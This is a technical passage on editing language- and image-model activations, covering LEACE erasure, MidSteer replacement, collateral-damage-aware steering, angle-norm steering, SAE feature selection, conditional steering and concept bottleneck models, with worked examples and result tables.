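They prove that linear classifiers can do no better than guessing exactly when every value of the concept has the same average activation. For a concept with two values, let δ be the difference between the two averages. An edit that turns x into Px + b turns this difference into Pδ, so it erases the concept exactly when Pδ = 0. Many matrices P satisfy this, and LEACE uses the one that minimises the average squared change, E‖Px + b − x‖². The solution is

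x′ = x − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ

where μ is the average activation and Σ the covariance matrix. The fraction reads how much of the concept the activation contains, using the vector Σ⁻¹δ, and the edit then subtracts that much of δ. So the best eraser reads with one vector and writes with another.

In the running example, suppose sentiment and formality are independent and both have mean 0 and variance 1. Then δ points along (1, −0.75) and Σ⁻¹δ along (1, 0), so LEACE gives the first section's corrected edit without using formality labels. An ordinary perpendicular projection along δ also erases sentiment, but its average squared change is 2.13, compared with 1.56 for LEACE.

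Belrose and colleagues erased gender from the activations that BERT, an early language model, produced for a set of short biographies. A classifier's accuracy at predicting each person's profession from these activations fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. The gap between men and women in how often the classifier identified the right profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but refitting the classifier to the edited activations raised the gap to 0.158.

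They then erased parts of speech, such as noun and verb, at every layer of larger models. They fitted the layers in order, because each edit changes the activations that later layers receive. The table gives the prediction loss in bits per byte. SAL is an earlier method that also erases the concept completely but ignores correlations between the coordinates.

| Edit | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 12B |
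|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Random subspace of the same size | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 4.69 |

More than half of the damage SAL did to LLaMA 7B was therefore unnecessary. Someone who had tried only SAL would have greatly overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech. LEACE prevents only linear methods from recovering the concept, so a nonlinear layer might still recover it.

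**Erasing a correlated concept.** Even the smallest edit can damage a concept the user wants to keep. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies chest X-rays in which doctors want to detect a collapsed lung but hide whether the patient has a chest tube. In the data, 88% of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. A perfect score, equal to 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise, would therefore average 0.88 in patients with a tube and 0.11 in the rest, so it would reveal some information about whether a patient has a tube.

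Erasing the tube forces these averages to be equal, for example by lowering the score of every patient with a tube by 0.77. A patient with both a tube and a collapsed lung then scores 0.23, barely more than the 0 of a patient with neither. The tube also becomes easy to detect among patients with a collapsed lung, because those with a tube score 0.23 and those without score 1. He and colleagues prove that, for linear scores, erasing one of two correlated concepts always either removes the linear signal for the other or leaves the erased concept readable among inputs that share the other's value.

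Their alternative removes only the differences *within* each diagnosis. It recovered most of the accuracy that linear classifiers lost with LEACE, and within each diagnosis the tube was about as hard to detect as after LEACE. But anyone who knows the diagnosis can still use the correlation to guess whether there is a tube. The user has to decide whether that counts as a failure, as with the specification in the second section.

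**Replacing a concept.** Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, extended this approach from erasing a concept to replacing it with another. Let c₁ be the covariance of the activations with a label for the old concept, and c₂ with a label for the new one. The smallest edit that gives the old concept the new one's covariance is

x′ = x + [c₁ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / c₁ᵀΣ⁻¹c₁] (c₂ − c₁)

The edit measures how much of the old concept is present and replaces that amount with the new concept. If c₂ is zero, the formula reduces to LEACE.

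A common alternative reflects the activation, which turns each concept into the other. Gaintseva and colleagues compared the methods by turning horses into motorcycles in SDXL, an image model. The score measures how well an image matches the word "motorcycle". The last two columns give FID, which measures how much a set of images changed.

| Method | Score, horse prompts | Score, motorcycle prompts | Change to cows | Change to legislators |
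|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 49.1 | 70.7 | – | – |
| Plain reflection | 69.5 | 52.9 | 42.7 | 24.6 |
| Reflection adjusted for covariance | 68.8 | 53.3 | 25.2 | 28.2 |
| MidSteer | 68.7 | 70.7 | 23.9 | 27.2 |

All three methods replaced the horses, but only MidSteer left the motorcycles unchanged. It also changed cows much less than the plain reflection did, though it changed legislators slightly more. The method with the smallest average change therefore doesn't change every concept the least.

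One experiment used MidSteer to replace toxicity with helpfulness in the language model Llama-2-7B-chat. At the highest reported strength, toxicity fell from 0.371 to 0.281, and the average score for four unrelated concepts, such as mathematics and politeness, stayed at about 8.5 out of 10. Plain reflection lowered that average to 3.1 without reducing toxicity. But with MidSteer the helpfulness score stayed at 0.117, so the method reduced toxicity without measurably replacing it with helpfulness.

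**Weighting the disturbance.** Some directions may matter more to the network than others. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, define collateral damage as the average squared change in the readings of all other features f:

E[(f·(x′ − x))²] = (x′ − x)ᵀ S (x′ − x), where S = E[ffᵀ]

One method keeps the activation's length fixed, requires a chosen alignment with the target direction, and searches for the point that does the least damage. If changes in every direction do equal damage, that point is found by rotating the activation towards the target. Since nobody has a complete list of features, the method estimates the matrix S as the average of xxᵀ over ordinary text, where x is an activation.

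They tested the method by steering four models towards a behaviour the models normally avoid. At equal success rates, accuracy on general tests was up to 20% better than with plain addition. Generation was only 0.9 to 4% slower than without steering. The gain over simple rotation was much smaller. Averaged over all steering strengths, the success rate was 0.2 to 2.1 percentage points higher than with rotation on three models and 0.7 points lower on the fourth, while accuracy differed by at most 0.3 points.

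The gain may be small because activations are a poor guide to which readings matter. Using the average of xxᵀ to estimate S assumes that features are written and read with the same vectors, which is not true in the earlier example with independent sentiment and formality. There, the average has the rows (1, −0.75) and (−0.75, 2.125). If length is free to change, the step that raises sentiment by 1 with the least estimated damage is (1, 0.35). This step raises formality by 0.88, which is worse than the 0.6 of the uncorrected step. Computing S from the two readers instead gives the step (1, −0.75), which leaves formality unchanged.

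Nguyen and colleagues also report that accuracy falls as their measure of damage rises, with a correlation below −0.9 on each of six tests. But the data points are methods run at different steering strengths, and stronger steering would increase almost any measure of distance, so the correlation doesn't show that their weighting is better than ordinary distance.

### Pushing too hard

Adding a vector changes both the direction and the length of an activation. If an activation of length 10 is perpendicular to the steering direction, adding a steering vector of length 10 raises its cosine similarity with that direction from 0 to 0.71 and its length to 14.1. If the activation had length 20, the same vector would raise the similarity to only 0.45. One steering strength can therefore be too weak for some tokens and too strong for others.

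Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, control the two changes separately. Let r be the activation's length, s the steering direction and v the direction of the part of the activation perpendicular to s, where s and v both have length 1. The steered activation is

y = βr(γs + √(1 − γ²) v)

The number γ sets the activation's cosine similarity with the concept's direction, and β multiplies the activation's length. The tests covered seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on truthfulness, toxicity and two sentiment datasets. The information about these concepts was in the direction of the activations, since probes worked almost equally well when every activation had been rescaled to the same length, while probes given only the length did little better than chance.

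The activation's length still affected text quality. At γ = 0.7, making the activation 20% longer cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 compared with keeping its length fixed. Target-concept scores varied by no more than about 2.5 percentage points across the lengths tested. The largest increase tested was 20%, so an even longer activation might do better.

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that strongly steering an activation without changing its length leaves less room for its other content. If the activation starts perpendicular to s and its cosine similarity with s, γ, rises to 0.7, the other content shrinks to √(1 − 0.49) = 71% of its original size. If the activation is also made 20% longer (β = 1.2), the other content shrinks only to 86%. Adding a vector until γ reaches 0.7 leaves the other content intact and makes the activation 40% longer. In the experiments, addition also preserved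 fluency and general knowledge better than rotation at fixed length.

The explanation may be incomplete, because many language models rescale the input to each layer to a standard length. In such a model, the next layer would receive the same rescaled input whatever the value of β, but a longer activation would reduce the relative weight of what later layers add to it. When the researchers added the same vector to every token, restoring the original length made little difference. Length seems to matter most when the method forces every token to the same high similarity.

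Rotation at fixed length also had an advantage, scoring highest on the target concepts even at γ = 0.5. It may be the better choice for a moderate change. All of these experiments edited a single layer about three quarters of the way through the model, so the best combination of angle and length could differ at other layers.

### A poorly chosen feature

Features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) differ in how cleanly they steer a model, and testing thousands of them is slow. Duan tried to predict the test results from statistics that require no steering. These include how similar a feature's decoder vector is to others, how often the feature is active at the same time as others, and how strongly its vector directly affects the output.

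To train the predictor, Duan steered 300 features in each of four models and measured two properties. *Stability* is the average cosine similarity, ignoring sign, between a feature's effect on the output in one context and its average effect. *Collateral* is the number of later SAE features that change noticeably, divided by the size of the change in the output. Duan then used the predictor to rank features not used in training, and steered the highest- and lowest-ranked ones in new contexts.

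| Model | Stability, predicted clean / messy | Collateral, predicted clean / messy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.61 / 0.54 | 3.49 / 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.88 / 0.80 | 0.68 / 0.71 (not significant) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.17 / 0.21 (not significant) | 0.43 / 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.22 / 0.21 (not significant) | 0.21 / 0.28 |

Only GPT-2 improved on both measures. In Llama, the features predicted to be clean had 26% less collateral than those predicted to be messy. The table compares the best features with the worst, so it overstates the benefit over choosing at random. In GPT-2, the stability advantage over random features was 0.03, less than half the advantage over the worst ones.

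The best single predictor also varied between models. It was the crowding of decoder vectors in GPT-2, the strength of the direct effect on the output for collateral in Pythia and Llama, and the length of the encoder vector in Gemma. Each new model therefore needs its own set of steered features before screening can start. Screening also can't help much when only one or two features represent the concept the user needs.

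An SAE often splits a concept into several similar features, so a single feature may hold only part of it. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) starts with the features that best separate positive from negative examples. It then adds features whose decoder vectors point in similar directions, giving more weight to closer matches. This raised the success rate by 0.02 to 4.5 percentage points in all 24 comparisons, which covered two models, three tasks and four ways of choosing the initial features. Fluency hardly changed. However, the paper doesn't measure effects on other concepts, which the added features could easily influence.

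A more direct approach is to build the steering vector from measured effects. In 2024, Sviatoslav Chalnev and colleagues used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to measure how steering vectors change the features of the resulting text. They fitted a linear function to these measurements and used it to find a vector predicted to change the target feature a lot and other features little.

In the running example, suppose a researcher doesn't know the readers but observes that adding (1, 0) raises sentiment by 1 and formality by 0.6, while adding (0, 1) raises only formality, by 0.8. Subtracting 0.75 of the second vector from the first cancels the change in formality and gives (1, −0.75), the isolated edit. Since the measurements come from the end of the network, they include any mixing in later layers. But the method needs many steered runs, covers only the effects that someone measures, and assumes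 that effects are additive.

### Steering only where it is needed

Sometimes a vector does what it should on the right inputs, and the side effects come from using it on all the others, like the extra refusals of safe requests in O'Brien and colleagues' study. *Conditional steering* addresses this by first checking whether the input meets a condition:

h′ = h + αv if q·h > τ, and h′ = h otherwise

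Here q is a vector that detects the condition, such as a harmful request, and τ is a threshold. Nguyen and colleagues describe several recent methods of this kind. Some restrict the edit to directions that ordinary requests don't use.

Suppose steering lowers accuracy on harmless questions by 5 percentage points. If a detector turns steering on only for requests it flags as harmful, and it wrongly flags 1% of harmless questions, the average loss on harmless questions drops to 0.05 points. If it catches 90% of harmful requests, the intended benefit falls by about a tenth. These averages can hide uneven effects, because false alarms probably concentrate on harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as a nurse's question about overdoses. Tests should therefore include many such questions.

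With conditional steering, the side effects are as large as before whenever the detector triggers, so the method helps most when the condition is rare and easy to detect. It does little for a user who wants every answer to be more cheerful without a change in formality. MidSteer uses a gradual version of the same idea, making its edit proportional to how much of the old concept it detects.

### Building the concepts into the network

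All of these remedies try to separate concepts in a network that has already been trained. In 2020, Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced an alternative, the *concept bottleneck model*, which is trained to predict a list of named concepts from the input and then compute its answer from those predictions alone. For example, a model that identifies birds might first predict wing colour and beak shape. A user can correct the wing colour and see how the answer changes.

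Changing one named concept can't alter the others, because the model has already computed them all. This isolates the edit, but it also blocks changes that should follow. If a model has separate variables for country and continent, changing Paris's country to Japan leaves it in Europe unless the user also changes the continent.

The named variables can also contain more than their names suggest, a problem known as *leakage*. Suppose a bottleneck has a single variable, the predicted probability that a text is formal, but the final answer also depends on sentiment. Training could produce these values:

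| Text | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Informal | 0.2 | 0.1 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the variable identifies formal texts perfectly. But the last part of the model can also recover the sentiment from small differences in the variable's value. If a user sets the variable to 1 to make a text count as formal, this removes the sentiment information, and the model may change its answer for reasons unrelated to formality. Anita Mahinpei and colleagues described such leakage in 2021.

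Testing within groups, as He and colleagues do, is useful here. Suppose the four kinds of text in the table are equally common. If we pick a positive and a negative text at random, the positive one has the higher value 75% of the time. If both are formal or both are informal, it always does. A test on the whole data set would therefore understate the leakage.

Rounding each value to 0 or 1 stops this kind of leakage, but the model then loses any information that the named concepts don't cover. That loss would be severe for a language model, since no short list of concepts covers everything needed to write a sentence. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2025), Chung-En Sun and colleagues therefore gave their text generator unnamed units alongside the named ones. They trained the unnamed units so that a classifier could not predict the named concepts from them. As with LEACE, the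 rest of the network may still be able to extract the information even if one kind of classifier can't.
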